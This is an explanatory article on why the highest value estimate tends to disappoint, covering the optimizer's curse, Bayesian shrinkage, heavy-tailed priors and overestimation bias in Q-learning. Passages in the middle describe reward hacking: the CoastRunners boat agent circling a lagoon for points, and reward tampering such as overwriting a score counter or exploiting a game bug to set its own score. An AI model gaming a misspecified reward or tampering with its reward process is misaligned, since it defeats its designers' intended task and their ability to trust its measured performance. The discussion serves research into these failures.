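# Implausibly High Returns as Evidence of Error in Learning Agents

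## Why the option that looks best tends to disappoint

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program (the agent) to make a series of decisions, using numerical feedback on how well it is doing. Many such agents estimate how well each available option would turn out, then take the option with the highest estimate. The highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high, so a surprisingly high one can mean either that the agent has found something very good or that the estimate is wrong. Researchers in decision analysis, statistics, machine learning and AI safety have proposed conflicting ways for an agent to handle this ambiguity.

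Suppose an agent steers a boat in a racing video game. At each step it observes a state (where the boat is and which targets are near) and takes an action, such as turning left. The game then gives it a *reward*, a number for that step, which here is the points for hitting a target. The *return* is the total reward over the whole race, usually with later points counting for somewhat less. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The agent can't observe that sum in advance, so it uses *value estimates*, also called Q-values, which are predictions of the return that will follow a given action in a given state. In one state, the estimate might be 1,000 points for turning left and 900 for turning right.

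All of these quantities concern the reward the agent receives. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish this observed reward from the intended or true reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind. An estimate can overestimate the observed reward, or it can predict the observed reward perfectly and still be a bad guide to what the designers want.

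### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a decision maker has *n* options with true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$, the values that an analysis with unlimited time and money would find. A more limited analysis yields estimates $V_1, \dots, V_n$. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true value over many repetitions. If the decision maker picks an option before seeing any estimates, the expected difference between its estimate and its true value is zero. But *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if the decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

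The proof takes one line. Call the chosen option *c* and the truly best option *b*. Then

$$V_c - \mu_c \;\ge\; V_c - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b .$$

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than *b*, and the right one because no estimate is higher than $V_c$. The true values alone determine which option is *b*, so $V_b - \mu_b$ averages zero. The overestimate of the chosen option, $V_c - \mu_c$, therefore averages zero or more. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) proved in *What causes post-decision disappointment?* that it averages strictly more than zero whenever there is some chance of picking an option other than the best. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

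Smith and Winkler's basic example has three options, all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of one. All three fall below zero only one time in eight, so seven times in eight the decision maker picks something that looks better than it is. To get the average size of the error, Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, starts from the probability that all *n* estimates lie below some number *v*. This is $F(v)^n$, where *F* is the cumulative distribution of a single estimate and *f* its density. The expected value of the highest estimate is then

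$$\int v \, n F(v)^{n-1} f(v)\, dv ,$$

which for three standard normal estimates comes to 0.85. The result scales. If three routes through the boat race are each worth 1,000 points and the agent's estimates have a standard deviation of 100, the best-looking route will carry an estimate of about 1,085 on average and will return 1,000.

More options make it worse:

| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the estimates |
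|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Smith and Winkler calculated the values for up to ten options. The figure for 30 comes from a textbook that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and the figure for 100 comes from the integral above. The values grow slowly (going from 10 options to 100 adds less than one standard deviation), but a learning agent may compare very many candidates.

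The expected disappointment is largest when the options' true values are equal, because then only noise separates the estimates. Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values evenly apart and measured how fast the disappointment fell. The numbers in their 2006 paper fall much too fast because of a mistake in the simulation, and Ben-Haim's notes still reprint them. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, a spacing of one standard deviation reduces the expected disappointment from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations, where the original paper had 0.22. It is 0.21 at a spacing of two and 0.07 at three. With a spacing of one, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates its value by more than half a standard deviation on average. Even a correct choice tends to disappoint, because the best option is more likely to be chosen when its own estimate happens to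 be high.

The size of the curse also depends on how correlated the errors are. Say two options are equally good, and each estimate is too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the decision maker picks an option with a high estimate whenever there is one. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the selected estimate is right on average. An error shared by every option therefore doesn't add to the curse, although it can still make all the estimates wrong.

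Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse lies in the over-optimistic forecast, and that choosing the option with the highest estimate may still be a fine decision. With three worthless options, for example, no other pick would have done better. This defence weakens when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of Muehlhauser's post gave an example with ten boxes of coins. One box has an almost exact label of 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are very noisy and range from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins, when the box marked 50 would have given them about 50.

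### Oil leases and jars of coins

In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so poorly. Thaler (1988) retells their reasoning in *The Winner's Curse*. Several firms bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, and each relies on its own experts' estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the firm with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner tends to have overvalued the tract.

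Thaler describes an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students in 48 auctions. Each jar was worth 8 dollars. The students' guesses averaged 5.13 dollars, but the winning bids averaged 10.01 dollars. Because each auction selected the highest bid, the winners overpaid on average even though the students' average guess was too low.

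The evidence from real auctions is more mixed. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 and found that 62% were dry and that the average lease lost 192,128 dollars in present value. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales under different assumptions about discount rates and oil prices, and concluded that the firms made money. They also found that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less. Thaler distinguishes a strong version of the winner's curse, in which the winner loses money, from a mild one, in which the winner gets less than expected. The mild version fits the lease data better, and it is the one that applies to an agent choosing among its own estimates.

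Harrison and March moved the idea from auctions to decisions within organizations in 1984. They used the term *postdecision surprise* for the realized value of the chosen option minus its estimated value. A positive surprise is felt as elation and a negative one as disappointment. Smith and Winkler adopted the term, gave the general result its present name and proposed a Bayesian correction that pulls high estimates back toward prior expectations. The mechanism is the same whether many bidders value one thing, as in an auction, or one decision maker values many things, as in Smith and Winkler's work. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives both cases from the rule that, among equally good candidates, the one with the highest score is the one with the largest error.

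Vilkkumaa and Liesiö estimated how much of the disappointment in real decisions comes from selection alone, using 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure projects that together cost 2.77 billion dollars more than estimated. In their model, selection accounts for most of this overrun, and systematic bias for only about 24%. Such bias is the usual explanation for overruns: planners are too optimistic or understate costs to win approval. The split depends on the model, since nobody learns what the rejected projects would have cost. If the split is roughly right, eliminating planners' bias would leave most of the overrun in place.

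### Four ways a value comes out too high

The optimizer's curse, as Smith and Winkler describe it, requires only *chance error*. The boat's agent has tried the left-hand channel five times, and its average return is high because the targets happened to be well placed. Further tries will correct the average.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this correction in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model from the Qwen family wrote four new versions of its instructions. The program scored them on a small set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 items not used for selection. With 16 selection items, the selection score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on the unused items. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This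 is roughly the expected drop, since sixteen times the data should cut random noise to about a quarter. In another set of runs, which started from instructions that were already good, the apparent gain on a question-sorting task with 16 selection items averaged 12.5 points, while real accuracy fell by 2.2.

More data helps only as far as its errors are independent. Arbuzov considers twelve judges trained so similarly that their biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging the twelve cuts chance noise to 0.29 of a single judge's, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would.

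*Extrapolation error* arises where data are sparse. Suppose the agent has almost never steered into a narrow side channel. Its value network still estimates the value of doing so from places that look similar, but that estimate is untested. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no policy could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. They then trained a predictive model on the simulated records, optimized the assignments against it and used the same model to evaluate the result. The model predicted gains of around 60%, in line with the 22% to 75% in published work on real programs.

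The model in that simulation passed the usual checks for accuracy and stability. Those checks use historical data, but an optimizer moves away from that data toward whatever assignments the model overrates. Bastani and colleagues also show that when a model is too simple to describe the world, even unlimited data of the same kind leaves it biased. After hearing the critique, one of the teams behind the real programs still established gains, using a method that doesn't rely on a predictive model. In the boat example, laps through the side channel would fix the estimate for that channel if the network is flexible enough to learn from them, but more laps of the main course would not.

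With *misspecification*, the estimate may contain no error. The boat race comes from a real game, CoastRunners, and OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and their colleagues trained an agent on it. They assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race quickly. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward along the way that is meant to make a task easier to learn, and notes that this one changed the optimal policy, so circling was the best thing to do under the reward as written.

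An agent that predicts a high score for the lagoon and then gets it experiences no postdecision surprise. Another thousand laps would only make it more certain of its prediction. The failure is the gap between observed and true reward, which the agent cannot detect from data on observed reward alone.

In *tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from gaming a badly written reward function, which leaves the function intact. The boat in the lagoon, for example, did not change the scoring rules. To show what tampering could look like, they cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. They also distinguish changing the reward function from corrupting the information it receives. In the boat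 race, overwriting the score counter would be the first kind of tampering, and feeding the scoring program false positions for the targets would be the second. With both kinds, the observed reward really is high, and it will be high again on every repetition. Misspecification and tampering are together commonly called *reward hacking*, and collecting more data of the ordinary kind corrects neither.

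Suppose the boat's agent has never seen a return above 1,000 points and now finds an action with an estimate of 50,000. If the cause is chance error, the agent should lower the estimate. If it is extrapolation error, the agent could test the action, or avoid it if testing is dangerous or impossible. If the reward is misspecified or open to tampering, the estimate may be accurate, but the agent should still avoid the action. The agent may also have found a shortcut that no player has found before, in which case skepticism would make it discard a valuable discovery. The agent sees the same number in every case, so it has to decide what to infer without knowing the cause.

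## Discounting high estimates toward what was expected

The boat's agent can weigh an estimate of 50,000 points against the returns it has already seen in the game. Smith and Winkler proposed doing this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, and in *The optimizer's curse* they called the approach "disciplined skepticism". The agent starts with a *prior distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible true value before it sees the estimate. It combines the prior with the estimate to get a *posterior distribution* for each option, then ranks the options by their posterior means.

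The simplest version uses normal distributions throughout. Say the options' true values have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\mu$, and each estimate $V$ is the true value plus an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma_V$. The posterior mean is then

$$\hat v = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,m, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+(\sigma_V/\sigma_\mu)^2}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ depends only on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between options. If errors and true values have the same standard deviation, $\alpha$ is one half and the estimate moves halfway to $m$. If the errors' standard deviation is three times as large, $\alpha$ is 0.1. Statisticians call this movement *shrinkage*. Shrinkage raises estimates below $m$, whereas ranking options by a lower bound on their value only reduces estimates.

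Review sites face the same problem, since a product with three perfect reviews can outscore one with hundreds of very good ones. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how the site BeerAdvocate solved it. In effect, the site gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site-wide average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. An agent could score routes through the boat race in the same way, using past attempts in place of reviews.

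### Why a correct prior removes the disappointment

The original estimates are right on average for a given true value, but a decision maker never knows the true value. It knows the estimates, and it uses them to choose. Smith and Winkler, in a passage that a reader quotes under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, call the key issue "proper conditioning": the forecast should be right on average given the estimates. The posterior mean has this property by definition,

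$$E[\mu_i \mid V_1,\dots,V_n] = \hat v_i .$$

The estimates alone determine the chosen option *c*, so $E[\mu_c - \hat v_c \mid V_1,\dots,V_n] = 0$ for every possible set of estimates, and the expected disappointment is zero. If the prior and the error model are correct, the posterior means already allow for everything that influenced the choice. This answers another reader of the post, who worried that the adjustment merely produces new estimates with the same problem.

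The guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the agent believes both standard deviations are 1. It will shrink an estimate of 2 to 1.0 instead of 0.4, and the true value will still fall short of the reduced estimate on average. If the agent instead underestimates the spread of the true values, it will shrink high estimates too far.

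In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal tested the correction on 30 imaginary charities. The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. With the correct weight of 0.8, overestimates and underestimates became equally common.

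### When the ranking changes

In that simulation, shrinkage didn't change which charity ranked first. If every option has the same prior and noise, all the estimates move toward $m$ by the same proportion and keep their order, so the agent picks the same option but expects less from it.

The order of the estimates can reverse when their noise is unequal. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 2 whose noise has standard deviation 1 shrinks to 1.0, while an estimate of 5 whose noise has standard deviation 3 shrinks to 0.5. The agent should therefore prefer the option with the lower estimate. If the prior's standard deviation were above about 2.1, the agent should prefer the option with the estimate of 5, because true values that high would be less unusual.

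titotal also ran a version in which half of the charities were "speculative", with errors four times as large as the others'. Taking the highest raw estimate meant picking a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Simply ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinkage did better still. It multiplied the speculative estimates by 0.2 and the others by 0.8, and it led to a well-evidenced charity 90% of the time.

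Both groups in this simulation had the same spread of true values. If one group had twice the noise but also twice the real variation, its estimates would deserve the same weight as before. The agent therefore has to base the discount on how large the noise is relative to how much the options could really differ, rather than on the noise alone.

### When a larger number should lower belief

Under the normal formula, a higher estimate with the same noise always means a higher posterior mean. For extreme estimates, this gives strange answers. Suppose the routes the boat's agent knows return 700 points on average with a standard deviation of 100, and the errors in its estimates have the same standard deviation. An estimate of 50,000 then gives a posterior mean of 25,350. This implies both a true return of about 25,350 and an error of almost 25,000 points, each of which would be astonishing.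 Most people would instead suspect a bug, but the formula doesn't include that possibility.

A small change makes room. Return to a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and noise of 1. Now suppose that 1% of readings are corrupt: they carry no information about the true value and are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The genuine readings follow a normal distribution with variance 2 (one from the true values and one from the noise), so their density at a reading *y* is $g(y) = e^{-y^2/4}/\sqrt{4\pi}$. The density of the corrupt ones is 0.1 throughout. By Bayes' rule,

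$$P(\text{genuine}\mid y) = \frac{0.99\,g(y)}{0.99\,g(y) + 0.01\times 0.1}.$$

A genuine reading implies an expected true value of *y*/2, and a corrupt one leaves the agent with its prior mean of zero. The overall expectation is the probability above times *y*/2:

| Reading | Probability that it is genuine | Expected true value | Expected true value if no readings were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
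| 2 | 99% | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 84% | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3% | 0.10 | 3.0 |

The expected value peaks at a reading of about 3.9. Above that, it falls as the reading rises, because the growing chance of corruption outweighs the higher value the reading would indicate if it were genuine. An agent choosing between readings of 4 and 6 should therefore take the 4. Cutting the corruption rate tenfold, to 0.1%, moves the peak only to about 4.7, because genuine readings become rare so quickly in that range. An error in the agent's estimate of how rare they become matters much more than an error in the corruption rate.

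The same result can occur without corruption, because an agent often doesn't know how noisy each estimate is, and an extreme reading is then itself evidence of noise. Suppose half the options have noise 1 and half have noise 3, and the agent can't tell which are which. A reading of 2.5 implies an expected true value of 0.64, but a reading of 5 implies only 0.53, because it almost certainly comes from one of the noisier options. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a related pattern in a simple model where performance combines skill and luck. As selection continues, the average skill of the survivors can first rise and then fall.

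In a third case from Karnofsky's post, bigger claims come with rougher estimates. Someone claims that an action has a value of *X*, and the error in the claim also has a standard deviation of *X*. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior mean is $X/(X^2+1)$, so a claim of 1 is adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Karnofsky used this to answer "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens an unimaginably large harm. Someone who gives the threat a fixed 0.01% chance of being real will pay if the threatened harm is large enough. With Karnofsky's adjustment, making the threat larger only weakens it. This result assumes that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error's standard deviation were fixed, the adjusted value would keep rising with *X*.

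### Heavy tails

These cases follow a general rule. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) recounts that Bruno de Finetti noticed in 1961 how Bayesian models handle outliers, and that Dennis Lindley suggested in 1968 that heavy-tailed distributions would make the conclusions more robust. A distribution has *heavy tails* if extreme values are rare but still far more common than under a normal distribution. In 1973 Philip Dawid worked out conditions under which a sufficiently extreme observation loses all influence. Anthony O'Hagan and others later extended the theory.

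What matters is which of the two distributions has the heavier tail. If errors are heavy-tailed and true values aren't, an extreme reading is probably an error, and the agent should go back toward its prior. If true values are heavy-tailed and errors aren't, an extreme reading is probably real, and the agent should largely abandon its prior. The table gives the posterior mean in both cases, using a standard normal distribution for one component and a Cauchy distribution (a standard heavy-tailed one, here with scale 1) for the other:

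| Reading | Both normal | Heavy-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 | 4.56 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 9.80 |

The three models roughly agree at a reading of 2 but disagree by a factor of almost fifty at 10, even though an agent that had mostly seen ordinary readings would struggle to tell which model was right. The corruption example is a case of heavy-tailed error. Researchers also ask whether errors have heavy tails when they study how far a language model can safely optimize a learned reward model.

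If the prior and the measurement error are both Cauchy, the posterior has two peaks, one near zero and one near the reading. Its mean lies halfway between them, at a value the agent should consider unlikely. The agent does better to consider both error and discovery as explanations than to act on the mean.

*Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of such results. The proofs cover models ranging from a single observation to many parameters, but O'Hagan and Pericchi acknowledge that the proofs don't begin to cover models as complex as those in routine practical use. A neural network that estimates values is well outside their scope. The rule is therefore a guide to what an agent would need to know, and no theorem guarantees that a real agent will follow it.

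### Evidence that agrees too well

An agent that doubts a high reading can measure again, but *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that repetition can backfire when there is even a small chance that the measuring process has failed. The paper's first example is a Roman pot found in Britain that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory tests the pot for a trace element found in British clay, and the test gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

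The probability that the pot is British peaks at 95% after five positive tests out of five, then falls to 62% after 20 out of 20. An uncontaminated British pot should have failed about six of those 20 tests, so 20 straight positives suggest that the pot is contaminated, which would make the test useless. On the same assumptions, a pot with 14 positives out of 20 would be about 99.8% likely to be British.

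Gunn and colleagues then model police line-ups, using figures from experiments in which eyewitnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They assume that in a biased line-up each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, acquitted defendants whom its judges unanimously found guilty, and Gunn and colleagues see the same logic in that rule.

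The decline in confidence depends on what happens when the process fails. If a failed test still carries some information, confidence drops for a while and then rises again as data accumulates. If 80% of the contaminated pots were British, a long run of positives would leave the probability of British origin at 80%. An agent therefore needs some idea of how its measurements fail as well as how often.

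Missing evidence can have a similar effect. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, imagine villagers who photograph rumored animals in a forest. A museum holds many blurry photographs of one animal and no clear ones. The blurry photographs show that many people have looked for the animal, and if it existed, one of them would probably have taken a clear picture. Chikina and Pegden prove that each extra piece of weak evidence can lower the probability of a claim, even though weak tests succeed more often when the claim is true. Their result requires that observers see only successful tests and are very uncertain how much interest the claim attracts. These conditions fit published research better than they fit an agent that logs all its own trials, since such an agent can count the failures.

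### Where the prior comes from

All of these calculations begin with a prior, and critics ask how anyone is supposed to get one. Christian Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, raised this objection in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts that the Bayesian correction may be excellent for an organization with ample records of both estimated and realized values, but most charitable causes have no such records. For those causes, he considers the correction a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple solution that requires something nobody has.

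Karnofsky had anticipated part of this, conceding that people can rarely make the adjustment with an explicit formula because they can't agree on the right comparison group. The prior for a deworming charity, for example, could come from other deworming charities, from health charities or from charities in general. But he argued that leaving the prior out is worse, since it means taking rough estimates literally, and that intuition draws on more information than a formula can. He also rejected flat discounts, such as multiplying every doubtful estimate by 10%, because the right discount depends on how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior. Christian Smith replies that adjusting by intuition is sensible critical thinking but not a Bayesian adjustment, since anyone who could describe their prior could do the formal calculation.

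The choice of prior can easily dominate the result. David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, considered an estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, can save a life for 100 dollars. He assumed that this figure came from the most cost-effective 5% of such charities. If the middle 95% of them spans four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, the prior expectation is about 4,500 dollars per life. If it spans only one order of magnitude, the expectation is about 260 dollars. Toby Ord, a philosopher who commented on the same post, agreed with adjusting estimates but argued that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution is right for Pascal's mugging. This objection is serious because, by the tail rule, Karnofsky's conclusion that larger claims deserve less weight need not follow if the prior has sufficiently heavy tails.

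The best general reply is to learn the prior from the estimates themselves. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and his 2007 paper with Rogard and Lu both do this with *hierarchical models*, which treat the options as draws from a common population and estimate that population's mean and spread. In the simplest case, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. If a hundred estimates have a variance of 2 and the errors are known to have a variance of 1, the true values have a variance of about 1, and each estimate should move halfway to the average. If the estimates vary no more than the errors alone would explain, as tends to happen when the options are equally good, each estimate should move almost all the way to the average.

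Gelman's 2007 paper applied the method to estimating the value of a decision tree made up of many two-way choices. Taking the better-looking option at every choice inflates the estimate. Besides hierarchical models, the paper tested a parametric bootstrap, which estimates the size of the bias by simulating new data from a fitted model. Gelman regards this problem and Smith and Winkler's choice among many options as cases of the same principle.

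Technology companies have the data that charities lack. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem at Meta, where teams run randomized tests of product changes and launch the ones that look best. The measured effects of launched changes are often too high, especially when the tests are too small to detect real effects reliably. Mudd and colleagues correct these measurements with priors estimated from data.

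Learning the prior requires many comparable options and a good idea of the errors in their estimates. titotal points out that the spread of estimates mixes real differences with mistakes, and that good data for separating the two usually exists only where uncertainty was already low. A correction goes too far if it treats shared errors as independent or ignores earlier discounts. GiveWell already multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13 because the estimates rest largely on follow-ups to a single experiment, and titotal thinks that also adjusting for the optimizer's curse would count the same problem twice. GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse and believes that its close scrutiny of programs already reduces it. titotal isn't fully persuaded, since a program that remains much more uncertain after equal scrutiny still has an unfair advantage.

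A learning agent has an advantage over a charity evaluator because it can compare thousands of its own estimates with the returns that followed. It can use those records to learn how much to shrink an ordinary estimate. The records are much less useful for an estimate fifty times higher than any return it has seen, because the right amount of shrinkage then depends on the tails of the distributions of true returns and estimation errors, where the agent has almost no data. The records also contain only observed rewards. If the score in the boat race is misspecified, a prior fitted to past scores can only correct estimates of the score, so a perfectly calibrated agent will still head for the lagoon.

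## Removing the upward bias in Q-learning

Shrinkage needs a prior, and the boat's agent has a poor one for returns it has never seen. Researchers working on Q-learning, an algorithm Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, instead treated inflated values as a known fault in how the algorithm computes its estimates, and they changed the computation. As a result, the agent never has to judge whether a particular estimate is too good to be true.

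Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*. Q-learning then updates its value estimate with the rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The estimate moves toward a *target*, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far it moves, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent has observed only $r$ and fills in the rest using its own estimate of the next state's value. This method, called *bootstrapping*, lets the agent learn at every step without waiting for the race to end. But the maximum is the highest of several noisy estimates, so every update is subject to the optimizer's curse.

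Suppose the boat approaches a fork where both channels are worth 1,000 points, and the agent estimates them at 1,080 and 950. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the move that leads to the fork includes 1,069 points for what comes next, instead of the correct 990. Before the agent has entered either channel, the update moves its estimate for the approach toward a value that is 79 points too high. If the approach now has the highest estimate of any move in the state before the fork, the next update carries most of the error back another step and may add a new one.

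### How large the bias is

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) analyzed this effect in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* after unexplained failures in tasks from robot control to chess. Their agents used function approximators, such as neural networks, which estimate values for unfamiliar states by generalizing from familiar ones, always with some error. Thrun and Schwartz assumed that all *n* actions in the next state are equally good, and that the errors in their estimated values are independent and uniformly distributed between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

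To find the average size of the largest error, rescale each error to a number *y* between 0 and 1, so that the error equals $\varepsilon(2y-1)$. All *n* rescaled errors lie below *y* with probability $y^n$, so the largest has density $ny^{n-1}$ and mean

$$\int_0^1 y \cdot n y^{n-1}\, dy = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Converting back gives $\varepsilon\left(\frac{2n}{n+1}-1\right) = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$. The target multiplies this by the discount factor, so the average overestimate in one update is

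$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

If the boat has five actions, the value estimates are off by up to 100 points either way, and the discount factor is 0.99, the overestimate is 0.99 × 100 × 4/6, or 66 points. With two actions it is 33. The formula gives the worst case for a given $\varepsilon$. If the best action leads the others by more than $2\varepsilon$, no error can change which action looks best, and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its maximum in navigation, where many moves lead to equally good places, and near zero in games where only a few moves are good.

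The bias does damage because it accumulates over repeated updates. If every update along a route adds the full bias, $c = \varepsilon\frac{n-1}{n+1}$, the overestimate *k* steps back from the end is $\gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots + \gamma^k c$, which approaches $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$ on a long route. For the boat, this limit is 6,600 points, even though no single approximation error exceeded 100.

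A bias that grows with distance can also reverse the order of the values. Suppose the only reward is 1 point for reaching a goal. The last move is worth 1, and the move before it is worth $\gamma$, but its biased estimate is $\gamma(1+c)$. If $\gamma$ is greater than $1/(1+c)$, the agent rates the earlier move above the one that reaches the goal. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, this happens once $\gamma$ passes 0.94. Farther from the goal, discounting leaves smaller gaps between neighboring values, so a smaller bias is enough to reverse their order. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that on a route of 60 steps with five actions, learning should fail if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.0094, which is less than 1% of the final reward. They assumed that the agent had already learned all the later values correctly.

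They then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal by going around an obstacle. With the best approximator they tried, learning failed completely when the discount factor was 0.98 or higher. One type of neural network often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although no return could exceed 1. An agent that knew this limit could have recognized the error from its size alone. The boat's agent has no such limit to check against, and even an agent that knew its limit could not use it to detect overestimates that stayed below it.

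### How noise makes a bad option attractive

A common textbook example shows how the bias changes behavior. The agent starts in a state with two moves. Moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Moving left also gives a reward of 0, but it leads to a second state with many actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. The expected return from moving left is therefore −0.1, so the agent should always move right.

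The agent has to learn this from samples. If the lottery has ten actions and the agent has tried each once, the highest of the ten rewards will average about 1.44. Q-learning values the lottery by its highest estimate, so moving left soon looks better than moving right. In 10,000 simulated runs, the agents at first went left much more often than right. Because they made a random move 10% of the time, they had to go left at least 5% of the time. Even after long training, they went left about 5 percentage points more often than that minimum. Going left supplies the data that corrects the estimates, but it lowers the agent's average reward in the meantime.

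*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) reports a more extreme case. The agent plays roulette and can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or leave the table. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the best policy is to leave at once. After 100,000 updates to the estimate for each action, Q-learning valued every bet at between 22.63 and 22.67 dollars. At the discount factor of 0.95, that is the value of winning about 1.13 dollars on every bet forever. Step sizes that shrank more slowly brought the estimates down to about 9.60 dollars, which is still absurd for bets that lose money on average.

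This error is hard to catch by inspecting the estimates, because they all lay within four cents of one another and none stood out. A rule that flags only unfamiliar actions would also have missed it, because the agent had tried every bet many thousands of times. Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action provably reaches the correct values given unlimited data, but in the roulette game its estimates were still far from correct after 100,000 rounds.

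### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

The bias arises because Q-learning uses the same estimates both to choose an action and to value it. Van Hasselt's *double estimator* separates the two jobs:

1. Randomly divide the results for each option into two sets.
2. Average each set separately, which gives every option two independent estimates.
3. Find the option with the highest average in set 1.
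4. Use that option's average in set 2 as its value.

The luck that helped the option win in set 1 has no effect on set 2, so the winner's average in set 2 is an unbiased estimate of its true value. Hu and Tang relied on the same principle when they scored their models' final instructions on items that were not used to choose those instructions.

But an agent that bootstraps wants to know the value of the best option, and the winner in set 1 may be a different one. If $a^*$ is the winner, $\mu_i$ the true value of option *i* and $\hat\mu^{(2)}$ an average from set 2, then

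$$E\big[\hat\mu^{(2)}_{a^*}\big] = E[\mu_{a^*}] \le \max_i \mu_i .$$

The inequality is strict whenever set 1 might select an inferior option, so the double estimator tends to underestimate. If all the options are equally good, the bias is zero because no choice can be wrong.

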